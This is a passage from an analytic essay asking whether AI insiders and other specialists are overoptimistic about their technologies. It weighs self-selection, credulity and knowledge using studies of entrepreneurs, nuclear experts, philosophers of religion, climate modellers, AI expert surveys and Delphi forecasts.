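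Averaging makes the outsiders look more accurate than they are individually, because their mistakes largely cancel out. An individual's typical error, measured as the root mean square, is 9.4 years for an entrant and 8.4 for an outsider. If each entrant then gets one more independent estimate of the same quality, her typical error falls to 7.1 years, which is lower than the outsider's. But the entrants' average is now 24.9 years, still further from the truth than the outsiders' 32.9. One entrant would then be a better source than one outsider, but averaging the views of a hundred outsiders would still give a more accurate estimate than averaging those of a hundred entrants.

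All of this assumed the milestone was 30 years away. Suppose it is really 15 years away and people's first estimates are unchanged.

| | Average first estimate | Error if the truth is 30 | Error if the truth is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 14.7 years | 15.3 years too early | 0.3 years too early |
| Everyone else | 32.9 years | 2.9 years too late | 17.9 years too late |

The entrants are now almost exactly right, although they joined for the same reason and hold the same opinions. Their first estimates are closer than the outsiders' whenever the milestone is less than about 24 years away. So selection can explain the whole disagreement without showing who is mistaken. An outsider who says "of course they believe it, that's why they work there" has explained why the two sides differ, but has given no reason to think the insiders are wrong.

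In 1863 a group of enthusiasts in Paris founded a society to promote heavier-than-air flying machines. Its members joined because they already believed in such machines, and they were right that people would build them. Their example doesn't prove that enthusiasts know best, since few people remember the societies that promoted machines that never worked.

### Does better reasoning remove the problem?

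*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, makes the argument about experts in general. String theorists are the natural people to ask whether string theory is true, but few people would take up the subject unless they thought there was something in it. According to the essay, this selection happens even if all experts are perfectly rational and share the same values and starting assumptions. It is enough that they come across different evidence by luck, and that people who already accept a field's premises find it more worth studying.

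One reader replied with a theorem of the game theorist Robert Aumann. Roughly, rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other to be rational cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. The essay's author answered that researchers would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones. Another reader thought string theory was a bad example because physicists reliably reach a consensus once good evidence is available. This usefully limits the argument, since selection matters most while evidence is scarce. If a decisive experiment can overturn an opinion, it won't survive for long just because of who joined the field.

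The essay's conclusion also needs a qualification, because a rational entrant would know that a striking first estimate is often a fluke. Suppose the true dates of many milestones average 30 years away with a standard deviation of 10 years, and people's errors have the same standard deviation. The best guess for someone whose first estimate is 15 years is then halfway between 15 and 30, or 22.5. Entrants who discounted their estimates like this would still be more hopeful than outsiders about the milestones they chose to work on, but across many milestones they would be right on average. Van den Steen gets a lasting bias because the people in his model start from different opinions, and the participants in the experiments had one because they didn't discount. How far selection makes real insiders err therefore depends partly on how well they allow for it, which we can't learn from reasoning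 alone.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Four kinds of evidence could do what a single survey of insiders and outsiders can't.

| Evidence | If reverse causation is right | If credulity is right | If knowledge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before entry | Future insiders are already more hopeful | No difference yet | No difference yet |
| Change over a career | Little change | Hope rises without new evidence | Hope rises or falls with the evidence |
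| Beliefs of people who leave | They stay hopeful | Hope fades | They keep what they learned |
| People assigned to a field | No gap appears | A gap appears | A gap appears, and the evidence justifies it |

Each kind of evidence has its own weakness. Many people leave a field because they have stopped believing in it, so a former employee's disillusionment is weak evidence of how the job affected her beliefs. People who left for unrelated reasons, such as a spouse's job abroad, would be more informative. Evidence about careers needs a comparison group, because the technology also changes over the course of a career. If AI researchers became more hopeful between 2015 and 2025, so did many people who had never programmed. Random assignment avoids these problems. The debating and courtroom experiments found that an assigned role changes what people believe, but the roles they assigned were not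 careers.

Even a clear result on the first three would not show whether researchers' judgments are accurate. Only outcomes can show whether a researcher who became more hopeful had seen good evidence or had just picked up colleagues' optimism.

### People who went to work for themselves

Some of the best evidence of this kind concerns self-employment. Earlier researchers had found that the self-employed overestimate their financial prospects by more than employees do. In *Entrepreneurship*, Dawson, de Meza and colleagues investigated whether they had already done so before becoming self-employed. They used the British Household Panel Survey, which began in 1991 with about 12,000 people. Interviewers asked each person every year whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time, and a year later asked how things had turned out.

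Employees who later became self-employed were already more optimistic than employees who never did. They were about 10% more likely to expect their finances to improve than employees with equal prospects and similar backgrounds who never became self-employed. For people established in self-employment, the difference was about 38%. For those who had gone back to a job, it was roughly what it had been before they became self-employed.

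Around a quarter of the gap existed before people started working for themselves. Most of it appeared when they started and disappeared when they stopped, which looks more like credulity than selection. Some of the increase could still be a selection effect, because the established group leaves out people who were about to give up, and the most hopeful may have held on longest. The researchers think the two explanations reinforce each other. It is easier to daydream about a new business than about a salary, so optimists expect to gain the most from working for themselves. AI research presumably offers at least as much room for daydreaming as running a business.

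Dawson and colleagues also had to rule out the possibility that the future self-employed had formed reasonable expectations and only looked too optimistic in hindsight. Suppose half of all workers would earn 100 in a job and the other half 50, while both kinds would earn 60 working for themselves. Nobody knows at first which kind they are, so everyone takes a job and expects to earn 75. The less productive half earn 25 less than they expected, realize which kind they are, and leave to work for themselves. The records would then show that the future self-employed had been too optimistic, even though 75 was a reasonable expectation. But this explanation doesn't predict that the future self-employed would start out with higher expectations than other employees, as they did in the British data.

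The same team later studied the earnings of business owners whose optimism had been measured while they were still employees (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, *Curb your enthusiasm*, 2019). Owners with above-average optimism earned some 30% less from self-employment than those with below-average optimism, after allowing for what each had earned as an employee. The researchers take this as a sign that mistaken expectations lead people to start businesses they should not have started. In this study, the optimism people brought with them was a poor guide to their own finances, but the owner of a struggling robotics firm may still be right about the promise of robots.

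### Attitudes to nuclear power before training

Nuclear experts usually rate the risks of nuclear power lower than the public does. The Swedish psychologists Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg and Lennart Sjöberg wondered whether this difference begins before the experts are trained. They asked 380 high school students about their attitude to nuclear power and how they rated various risks, especially those of handling and disposing of radioactive waste.

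Students specialising in technology or economics worried least about nuclear risks and had the most positive attitudes to nuclear power. Drottz-Sjöberg and Sjöberg suggested that future experts will come from groups who already see the risks as lower as teenagers. If so, much of the gap between experts and the public can't come from professional training or a power company salary.

The economics students make this more convincing, because they were among the least worried even though their courses presumably taught them little about reactors. Technical knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason. But the study didn't follow the students to see which of them became nuclear engineers, and by 17 a technology student has already chosen the subject and spent time among classmates who chose it too. Girls also rated most of the risks higher than boys did. If more boys than girls took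 technology, that may explain part of the difference between courses. The study also can't show whether the relaxed or the worried students judged the danger more accurately.

### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are a more extreme case, with no commercial product involved. *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion* (Kraay, 2013) reports that in the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 295 of the 1,803 respondents with doctorates (about 16%) accepted theism or leaned towards it. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 70 of 101 did (about 69%). Either the arguments for God look better to people who study them closely, or people in the field come to believe for bad reasons, or believers are the ones who find the field worth studying.

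De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, surveyed the specialists, recruiting them through a mailing list and philosophy blogs. She analysed answers from 139, of whom 85 were theists. When she asked why they had taken up the subject, 44% mentioned a religious upbringing, their religious identity or a religious experience. A third mentioned philosophical interest, and only 7% said they wanted to spread or defend their faith. One Italian Catholic said that philosophy deepened his faith by putting it into question.

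De Cruz also asked how their beliefs had changed. Seventeen people had gone from belief to unbelief or agnosticism, often as undergraduates, and 13 had gone the other way. One man began to lose his faith in his second year at university while reading David Hume's dialogues on religion. Another started as an atheist and worked through many arguments, and the ones for God seemed stronger.

Her figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Of the 118 people who were theists, atheists or agnostics at the time of the survey, 85 were theists. Eleven of those had once been atheists or agnostics, while 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. So about 86 of the 118 started as believers, compared with 85 at the time of the survey. The field's large majority of theists seem to have already been theists when they entered it. Reverse causation predicts this, and it is hard to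 reconcile with the idea that studying the subject makes people believe.

Although the total stayed steady, some people did change their minds. About a third of those who started without belief acquired it, while only a seventh of the believers lost theirs. These changes balanced out because there were so many more believers at the start. An atheist who enters the field may therefore be fairly likely to change his mind, for good reasons or bad. But the figures rely on people's own recollections, and philosophers like to think that arguments changed their minds. The figures also leave out anyone who lost her faith and then left the field.

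De Cruz then asks whether a philosopher who learns this should become less confident. She thinks self-selection alone gives him no reason to. A Christian who took up the subject because of his upbringing would need an independent reason to think his views unreliable, such as Christians being worse at philosophy. She worries more about the options that a uniform field never considers. If you carefully chose between three answers to a puzzle, then discovered that someone had torn out the page listing 27 others, you should be less confident, even if you had compared the three fairly. Most philosophers of religion have weighed Christianity against scientific naturalism, but few have looked closely at polytheism or Jainism.

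De Cruz's conclusion about self-selection seems right for a philosopher, who can examine his own arguments, but it doesn't help an outsider who only counts how many philosophers believe. If believers are much more likely to enter the field, we would expect a large majority of believers whether or not God exists, so the majority is weak evidence. The outsider would learn more from the people who changed their minds and from their reasons for changing. Her worry about missing options also applies to technology. A field whose members were all drawn to one technique may judge that technique fairly and still overlook alternatives.

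### What is missing for AI researchers

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey of machine-learning researchers, cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI that had been made by 2018. Five years after that count, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They also checked whether some kinds of researcher were more willing to take part than others, which matters because a survey's respondents can be a selected group, just as a field's members are.

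But everyone in that survey had already published at a leading AI venue. By that point, researchers have chosen the field, trained in it and spent years among people who made the same choice. Even with a better response rate, the survey couldn't show what they believed at 20, or what their classmates who went into medicine or chip design believed.

A study could separate the explanations by asking computer science students for dated, numerical forecasts before they specialise. It would then put the same questions every year to those who join AI companies, those who stay at universities and those who leave AI. Some questions would have to be short-range, so that the researchers could score the answers during the study and distinguish credulity from knowledge.

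Researchers may also be able to approximate random assignment by comparing applicants who just got an offer from an AI company with the many who just missed one. The two groups probably had much the same hopes for the technology. If their forecasts were similar when they applied but very different three years later, it would be hard to attribute the difference to who wanted the job.

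## Does enthusiasm rise steadily with closeness?

Enthusiasm may not rise with every step closer to a technology, even if people inside a field expect more of it than people outside. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the makers of guidance systems for nuclear missiles, argues in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that the most confident people are one step away from a technology, and that the people who make it have more doubts.

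### The certainty trough

MacKenzie plotted uncertainty against distance from the production of knowledge. Uncertainty is high among the people closest, who run the tests, because they know how much judgment went into the results. It falls to a trough among people who are committed to the technology but rely on what the producers tell them. It rises again farther out, among people who feel alienated from the enterprise or favour a competing technology.

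His main case was the accuracy of American intercontinental missiles. Nobody has fired one in a war, so estimates of their accuracy rest on test flights and calculation. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post about one of his articles, reports that people who helped to produce the accuracy figures were often less sure of them than people who relied on them at second hand. People who wanted the money spent on bombers instead doubted the figures most. One was Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, who made the missiles' accuracy a campaign issue.

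The same post objects that the curve relates doubt only to distance, when other things also affect it. Goldwater's doubts probably had more to do with his politics than with his distance from the test range. A farmer who never thought about missiles was further away than Goldwater, but there is no reason to suppose she doubted them more.

Research on transplants supports this. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, used the trough to interpret interviews and focus groups about xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. *Expectations in transplant innovation* (2003), a summary of the workshop where they presented this work, reports that some laboratory scientists were highly uncertain about xenotransplantation's prospects, while surgeons and other professionals were often far more positive. Members of the public with no stake were fairly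 positive too, although the risks surprised them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who stood to benefit from this kind of research, were wary after too many premature announcements of success.

So a distant group was hopeful and a group of potential users was doubtful, roughly the reverse of what the curve predicts. Brown and Michael answer that the trough narrows over time, as disappointment spreads and fewer groups remain confident. At the same workshop, another team described a project in which specialists and citizen panels assessed the options for kidney patients. Both favoured better transplant services and healthier living over xenotransplantation and embryonic stem cells, so on this question the specialists were no keener on new technology than the citizens.

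Brown and Michael also noticed that scientists who were uncertain in private made confident claims when they acted as entrepreneurs. They suggest that an entrepreneur is a user of the researcher's knowledge, even when the two are the same person, and so belongs in the trough. This may well describe how scientists talk, but it makes the theory hard to test. If every confident scientist counts as a user and every doubtful user counts as disappointed or alienated, the trough will fit whatever people say. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to classify people by their work before hearing their opinions.

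Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that project teams at Google bet more optimistically on their own projects than long-serving engineers did. This goes against the idea that enthusiasm dips among the people closest to a technology, because the teams presumably knew their own projects' difficulties best.

Being uncertain about a technology is also different from expecting little of it. Two engineers might both expect a milestone in 2032, but one feels sure it will come between 2030 and 2034, while the other thinks any year from 2028 to 2060 is possible. The second is less certain, but her central estimate is just as optimistic. The people who build a technology could therefore have many doubts about their own results and still expect more of it than the public does.

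### Climate modellers and their neighbours

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that climate modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying their models' shortcomings. This challenges the near end of MacKenzie's curve, which implies that the producers of a technology are the best judges of its accuracy. For *Seductive Simulations?* (Lahsen, 2005), she observed and interviewed scientists who build the computer models used to project climate change, known as general circulation models, and the atmospheric scientists who work with them.

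*Truth Machines* (2006), a post on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes some of her evidence. At NCAR, an American centre for atmospheric research, meteorologists complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality". One said the modellers had built a shell "into which external ideas do not enter". Some modellers joked about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite when its data didn't support their model. A reader of the blog instead took the joke as a sign that modellers were well aware of the uncertainty.

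The meteorologists weren't neutral either. Most would have liked a chance to validate the models themselves, so they may have had a professional grievance as well as relevant knowledge. On MacKenzie's curve, they could count as close users, who should be confident, or as people committed to a different way of doing science, who should be doubtful. Lahsen's evidence refutes the trough only if they count as close users.

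*Trusting the Models* (2006), a blog post by John Fleck, gives an example of the habit she described. Two researchers had simulated the climate of Mexico's Yucatán region to study whether drought contributed to the collapse of the Maya. Their model produced irregular periods of very low rainfall, and they wrote that this confirmed such droughts were characteristic of the region. Fleck points out that the result showed only that the droughts were characteristic of the model. He admits his criticism was a little unfair, because most of the paper was careful about the model's faults.

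Lahsen replied under Fleck's post that she didn't want people to use her study against modellers. Her paper quotes modellers who warn against believing whatever a model produces, and she thinks people in every field are prone to the same mistake. She doesn't think scientists who work with observations have privileged access to reality either. Another commenter guessed that a modeller who is too easy on her own model will be less generous to other people's. That would fit the research on the planning fallacy, in which people were too hopeful about their own projects but not about anyone else's.

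Lahsen also found it hard to separate producers from users, because people at many sites contribute to a climate model. A scientist who writes the code for clouds may have to trust other people's code for the oceans. The same problem arises at a large AI company. An engineer who keeps the data centre running counts as an insider, but may know little more than a customer about what the next model will be able to do.

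### AI experts and the American public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups using surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and weighted the answers to represent the country. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 experts, whom it found by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so the experts include both people who study AI's effects and people who build it.

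| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
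| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

The experts were far more positive about AI overall than the public was, but they worried as much about inaccurate information. Only about one in ten people in either group thought AI would be good for elections.

Most of these questions measure whether people expect AI's effects to be good, not how large they expect them to be. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, which is bad for drivers but probably reflects higher expectations of self-driving trucks. The experts were more confident that AI's overall effect would be good, but it isn't clear that they expected a larger effect, because the public was more likely to expect job losses overall.

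Men and women also gave very different answers. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among the public, the figures were 22% and 12%. Female experts were therefore closer to men in the general public than to male experts. The transplant researchers had found a similar difference, with men's panels tolerating the riskier new technologies more than women's panels did.

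Pew's figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, about 50% of the experts would have been positive instead of 56%, so the mix of men and women explains only a small part of the gap with the public. But something other than working on AI must explain the 27-point difference between male and female experts, since both groups work on it. Men and women may work in different parts of the field, or they may have differed before they entered it.

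The experts' trust in companies also varied with where they worked. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This doesn't show whether the two groups disagreed about what AI would be able to do.

A comparison of two groups can't show whether enthusiasm rises steadily with closeness or peaks somewhere between the two groups. Pew's sample of the public includes people who depend on AI, people who feel threatened by it and people who hardly think about it. Suppose one adult in ten is a committed user, and 70% of these users expect a positive effect, compared with 11% of everyone else. The figure for the whole public would still be 17%, even though the committed users were more enthusiastic than the experts.

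### Disagreement among people who know AI well

The AAAI survey seems to point the opposite way from Pew's. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, 76% of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. Of the respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reported this under a headline that described the money as going into a dead end. But a method can fall short of AGI and still repay the investment, and a researcher can expect a great deal from it while doubting that it will produce AGI. Most respondents didn't regard AGI as the main goal anyway, since 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

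We can't tell from the overall result whether company researchers disagreed with academics. Company researchers made up 19% of respondents, and 24% of all respondents chose neither of the "unlikely" answers, so that 24% could include every company researcher or none.

Some of the academics may also resemble the supporters of bombers. The AAAI report has a chapter on the diversity of approaches to AI research, and a researcher who has spent her career on an approach other than scaling has a reason to doubt that scaling is enough. She would be at the far end of MacKenzie's curve, among people committed to a rival technology, although she knows far more about AI than most of the people who use it.

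The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, runs a survey better suited to comparing groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, in which 339 experts make precise forecasts about AI every month. Arvind Narayanan, the critic of overconfident technologists, co-wrote the paper.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, about AI's future role in science and medicine. Among the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize.

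According to an automated summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's early results, the differences among the four kinds of expert were statistically small. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected somewhat slower progress. If working in the industry greatly raised people's expectations, the industry professionals should have stood out from the economists and think-tank staff, but apparently they didn't.

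This is some of the best evidence against a steady rise, but the groups are small. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the average forecasts of 57 industry professionals and 63 computer scientists is 25 × √(1/57 + 1/63), or about 4.6 points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 9 points, so a smaller real difference would be easy to miss on a single question. "Industry professional" is also a broad category, and the average view of 57 of them may not resemble the views of Altman or Amodei.

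Experts can also disagree with one another even when the differences between professions are small. In April 2026, InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reported that surveyed experts in academia, industry and policy largely agreed that AI would reshape the economy but disagreed sharply about how much.

The wording of one LEAP question caused a misunderstanding about what the experts believed. They were given descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. An answer of 23% could come from an expert who thinks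 rapid progress has a 23% chance and that everyone will recognise it if it happens, or from one who is certain that progress will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid.

LEAP can also follow the same groups over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, which was the first to repeat a question from round one, held in summer 2025. Repeated questions could test the knowledge explanation, which predicts that the gap between groups will shrink as evidence becomes public. The fourth round, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered how AI would affect AI research. People at AI companies have more private information about this than about most subjects, so a gap between industry and the other groups would be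 especially informative.

### Knowing less and using more

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who know less about AI are generally more receptive to using it. The pattern appeared in a comparison of countries and in several studies of individuals. In one of those studies, American students who understood AI less were more likely to use it for their assignments.

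Tully and her colleagues found that people who knew little about AI were keener to use it because it seemed magical to them, even though they thought it less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did. They felt awe when AI did something that appeared to need human qualities, such as offering emotional support. For tasks that don't seem to need those qualities, such as analysing test results, the better-informed people were more receptive.

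This doesn't contradict Pew's finding that experts are more positive about AI than the public. Among ordinary people, knowing more about AI may reduce their wonder at it, and with it some of their wish to use it. But someone who feels less wonder at a technology can still think it is worth a career. AI specialists are also a small and unusual group, and many of them probably chose the subject because they expected a lot from it.

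### Different questions and different kinds of closeness

The four surveys seem to conflict mainly because they asked about different things and defined closeness differently.

| Survey | What it measured | Kind of closeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Whether AI's effects will be good | Working on AI or studying it | Experts much more positive than the public |
| AAAI | Whether one method will achieve AGI | None, because it surveyed only AI researchers | Most thought it unlikely |
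| LEAP | Probabilities of particular developments | Profession | Small differences between kinds of expert |
| Tully, Longoni and Appel | Willingness to use AI | Knowledge of AI | Less knowledge, more willingness |

One person could fit all four results. A university researcher might expect AI to be good for the country, doubt that scaling will produce AGI, make much the same forecasts as an economist, and refuse to discuss personal problems with a chatbot. She would look like an enthusiast in Pew's survey but a sceptic in a headline about the AAAI survey.

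None of the four surveys reports separately on people who depend on a technology without producing it, the group that matters most to MacKenzie's theory. In AI, this group would include executives who have reorganised their companies around the technology and consultants who advise others to do the same. If the trough applies to AI, they should be more confident than the engineers who train the models. Lütke of Shopify expected more upheaval than Altman did, but a proper test would need a few hundred people like each of them.

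## How accurate were specialists about earlier technologies?

It is too early to check most forecasts about AI, but European governments were already asking specialists about the future of technology in the early 1990s, and many of the dates in those forecasts have passed. The governments often used Delphi surveys, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior person to dominate, and the second round lets people learn from one another.

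The Austrian economist Gunther Tichy analyzed two of these surveys, a German one from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. He reported in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002) that the more people said they knew about an innovation, the more optimistic they were about it.

### Optimism and self-rated knowledge

*Das ExpertInnen-Delphi* (Aichholzer, 2002) describes the Austrian survey. Working groups totalling 128 members wrote 271 short statements, each describing an innovation in which Austria might take the lead within 15 years. One described biosensors that would detect allergens in air or water and warn people with asthma. In the summer of 1997 the organisers collected answers from 1,638 people in research, business, public administration and user groups, and 1,127 of them answered again in the autumn.

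For each statement, respondents rated their own knowledge from 1 (best) to 5. They used the same scale to rate how likely Austria was to realise the innovation within 15 years. The organisers ignored answers from people who rated their own knowledge 4 or 5. Even the less expert respondents in the results therefore had a fair knowledge of the subject, so the results can't be used to compare experts with the general public.

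Among people who gave their own knowledge the top rating, those who worked in business were more optimistic than academics or officials. They were most optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how new it was and whether their country could lead in exploiting it commercially. Tichy sees this as support for the insider hypothesis, roughly that people involved in a technology overrate its prospects. He attributes their optimism to their involvement and to underestimating how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to use it.

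An earlier article, Tichy's *Marktnischen mit Chancen auf österreichische Themenführerschaft* (2000), seems to contradict the finding about business. Among all the Austrian respondents, scientists were more positive than business people on most questions, and business people were more positive only about the chances of commercial leadership. But the scientists also rated their own knowledge higher, which could explain the different result. Suppose an innovation is expected to succeed by 70% of the business people who give themselves the top rating, 60% of the scientists who do, and 40% of everyone else. If half the scientists but only a tenth of the business people give themselves the top rating, then scientists are more hopeful overall, by 50% to 43%, even though business people are more hopeful among those with the top rating.

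Each group also tended to be most positive about its own part. Scientists saw the best chances of Austrian leadership in research, business people saw them in commercial exploitation, and officials were the most likely to find the innovations desirable. Tichy thought this showed that people were uncritical of their own activity. It could also mean that each group knew its own part best, since a manufacturer ought to know more about selling than a chemist.

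### Optimistic compared with whom?

Tichy calls the top experts' optimism a bias, but he compared groups of respondents with one another, not with what later happened. The difference could mean that the top experts were too hopeful or that the others were too gloomy. All three explanations of insider optimism predict that people who know more will be more hopeful, so this result alone can't distinguish between them.

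Another possibility is that generally confident people rate both their own knowledge and the innovation's prospects highly, without either rating affecting the other. Tichy concluded that self-rating is an acceptable way to select experts. However, it may also favor people who are confident in general.

One detail counts against the knowledge explanation. The link between knowledge and optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, such as a new way to certify buildings or finance adult education. If specialists were more hopeful because of private information, we would expect the largest gap for pioneering technical work, such as a new material that exists in two laboratories, because outsiders know the least about it. The pattern better fits Tichy's suggestion that the people most involved underestimate how hard it is to put things into practice.

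The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Delphi Austria*, a summary of the project, reports that the respondents as a whole were ambivalent about organisational innovations and had some doubts that they could be realised. Of the 29 innovations they considered newest, the 20 technical ones had an average feasibility mark of 2.61, and the nine organisational or mixed ones had a slightly worse average of 2.79. Quieter trains got 2.28, while a system that would let people alternate between paid work and financially secure periods of study got 3.12. Respondents generally thought institutions were harder to change than machines, but those who claimed the most knowledge made the least allowance for this.

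The 15 years ended in about 2012, so a researcher could now test the marks for resolution. The test would check whether innovations with good marks came true more often than those with bad ones, and whether the top experts' marks predicted this better than everyone else's. The marks can't be given a Brier score or tested for calibration, because school marks aren't probabilities.

### What respondents wanted to happen

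On average, 92% of respondents considered an innovation on the Austrian list desirable. That matters because people tend to think that what they want is likely. *Desirability bias in foresight* (2011) found that participants in six Delphi studies consistently rated developments they wanted as more probable than those they felt neutral about, and developments they didn't want as less probable. The bias shrank from one round to the next but did not always disappear. Outsiders have it too, although someone who has spent ten years on a technology presumably wants it to succeed more than most people do.

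The way the Austrian statements were chosen would also have raised the marks. The working groups were looking for areas where Austria had good prospects, so they picked whatever looked most promising to them, and Van den Steen's model predicts that people will overrate options they pick this way. Other specialists on the panel answered for themselves, but if the same early results had impressed them, they would have made the same mistakes.

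Seeing other people's answers should correct some of this, but the best-informed respondents may be the least willing to change theirs. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* ("The influence of expertise on response behaviour in Delphi studies", 2001) tested how experts respond to the group's view, using data from *Delphi '98*, a later German survey of more than 1,000 topics in 12 fields. The greater the respondents' expertise, the less likely they were to agree with the average estimate of when something would happen, so experts did little to help the panel reach a consensus.

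This could be stubbornness, but it could also be sensible, because a specialist who has read the latest results has less to learn from an average that includes people who haven't. The German analysis reports how far experts were from the average but not whether they were above or below it, so it doesn't confirm that the top experts were more optimistic. It does suggest that agreement at the end of a Delphi survey comes largely from the less expert members moving towards one another. Outsiders will therefore often be mistaken if they take that agreement as a sign that the leading specialists have been persuaded.

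In most of the 12 fields, people with less expertise were less likely to take part in the second round. If Tichy is right that optimism rises with knowledge, a panel could become more optimistic between rounds even if no one changed their mind, because the less optimistic members were more likely to drop out.

### Checking the dates in Britain

*The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) compares forecasts with outcomes, which Tichy's study does not. It checks a set of Delphi forecasts from Britain's Technology Foresight Programme, which the government launched in 1994, after their dates had passed. On average, the experts had expected about two thirds of the statements to be realised by 2004, but only a fraction had been by 2006.

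Even a well-calibrated panel would miss many of its dates. If an expert says 2003 and means that the development is as likely to come before that date as after it, such forecasts should prove too early half the time. The panels expected two thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, so if they were well calibrated, at least half of those, or about a third of the whole list, should have been on time. The British results are a problem because the shortfall was so large and because the experts had two extra years.

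Experts can also expect a technology too soon without any wishful thinking. Suppose a new kind of battery needs five separate advances, each with an 85% chance of being ready by 2004. If the advances are independent, the chance that all five will be ready is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. An engineer who considers the advances separately will find each one likely and may not notice that the battery is more likely than not to be late, a mistake close to the planning fallacy.

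Brandes separates honest optimism from strategic exaggeration, in which experts give an early date because it helps them. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, similarly lists strategic misrepresentation separately from optimism bias. The British experts had a motive to exaggerate. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reported in 1997 that the programme was intended to tie public spending on science more closely to wealth creation. A chemist who told such a programme that her field would produce nothing useful before 2020 would have given the government a reason to fund other research instead.

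The Austrian organisers even attracted respondents by offering them influence. Aichholzer explains that people take part in a Delphi survey mainly for the chance to learn and to influence policy, and that the invitations stressed that the results would reach the minister. The survey was a decision Delphi, which tries to coordinate the people whose choices will shape the future. Wolf Rauch, who introduced the term, wrote that reality in such a survey "is not predicted or described; it is made". An optimistic answer is therefore partly a proposal. If enough respondents give it, the technology may receive funding and the forecast may come true, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone foresaw the outcome.

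Anonymity doesn't discourage exaggeration. It protects junior researchers who disagree with their professors, but it also means that nobody will confront a professor who exaggerates. To find out how much of the British error was honest, a researcher would need to compare answers that affected funding with answers from similar experts who had nothing to gain, or who would lose money if they were wrong.

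Brandes's comparison of forecasts with outcomes is much better evidence of error than Tichy's comparison between groups. But it doesn't show that outsiders would have done better. Testing that would require outsiders' forecasts from 1994 for the same statements, and those might have been even less accurate. Other Delphi surveys seem to have done better than the British one. Aichholzer, writing before Brandes, cites two studies from the mid-1990s that found technology Delphis had a passable hit rate.

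### Energy costs that fell faster than experts expected

Forecasts of energy costs show that specialists are not always too hopeful, which makes their errors harder to correct for. In 2015 Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and his colleagues asked 163 wind power experts to forecast the cost of electricity from wind. The median forecasts were that costs would fall by 24–30% by 2030, depending on the type of turbine, and by 35–41% by 2050. The forecast for 2030 works out at about 2% a year.

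Over the next five years costs fell much faster than that. When Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 (published in *Nature Energy* in 2021), the experts expected costs to fall a further 37–49% by 2050. Their new cost estimates for 2050 were about half the 2015 predictions. Only the first five years test the experts' accuracy, since the rest compares one forecast with another, but over those years the people who knew wind power best underestimated how fast its costs would fall.

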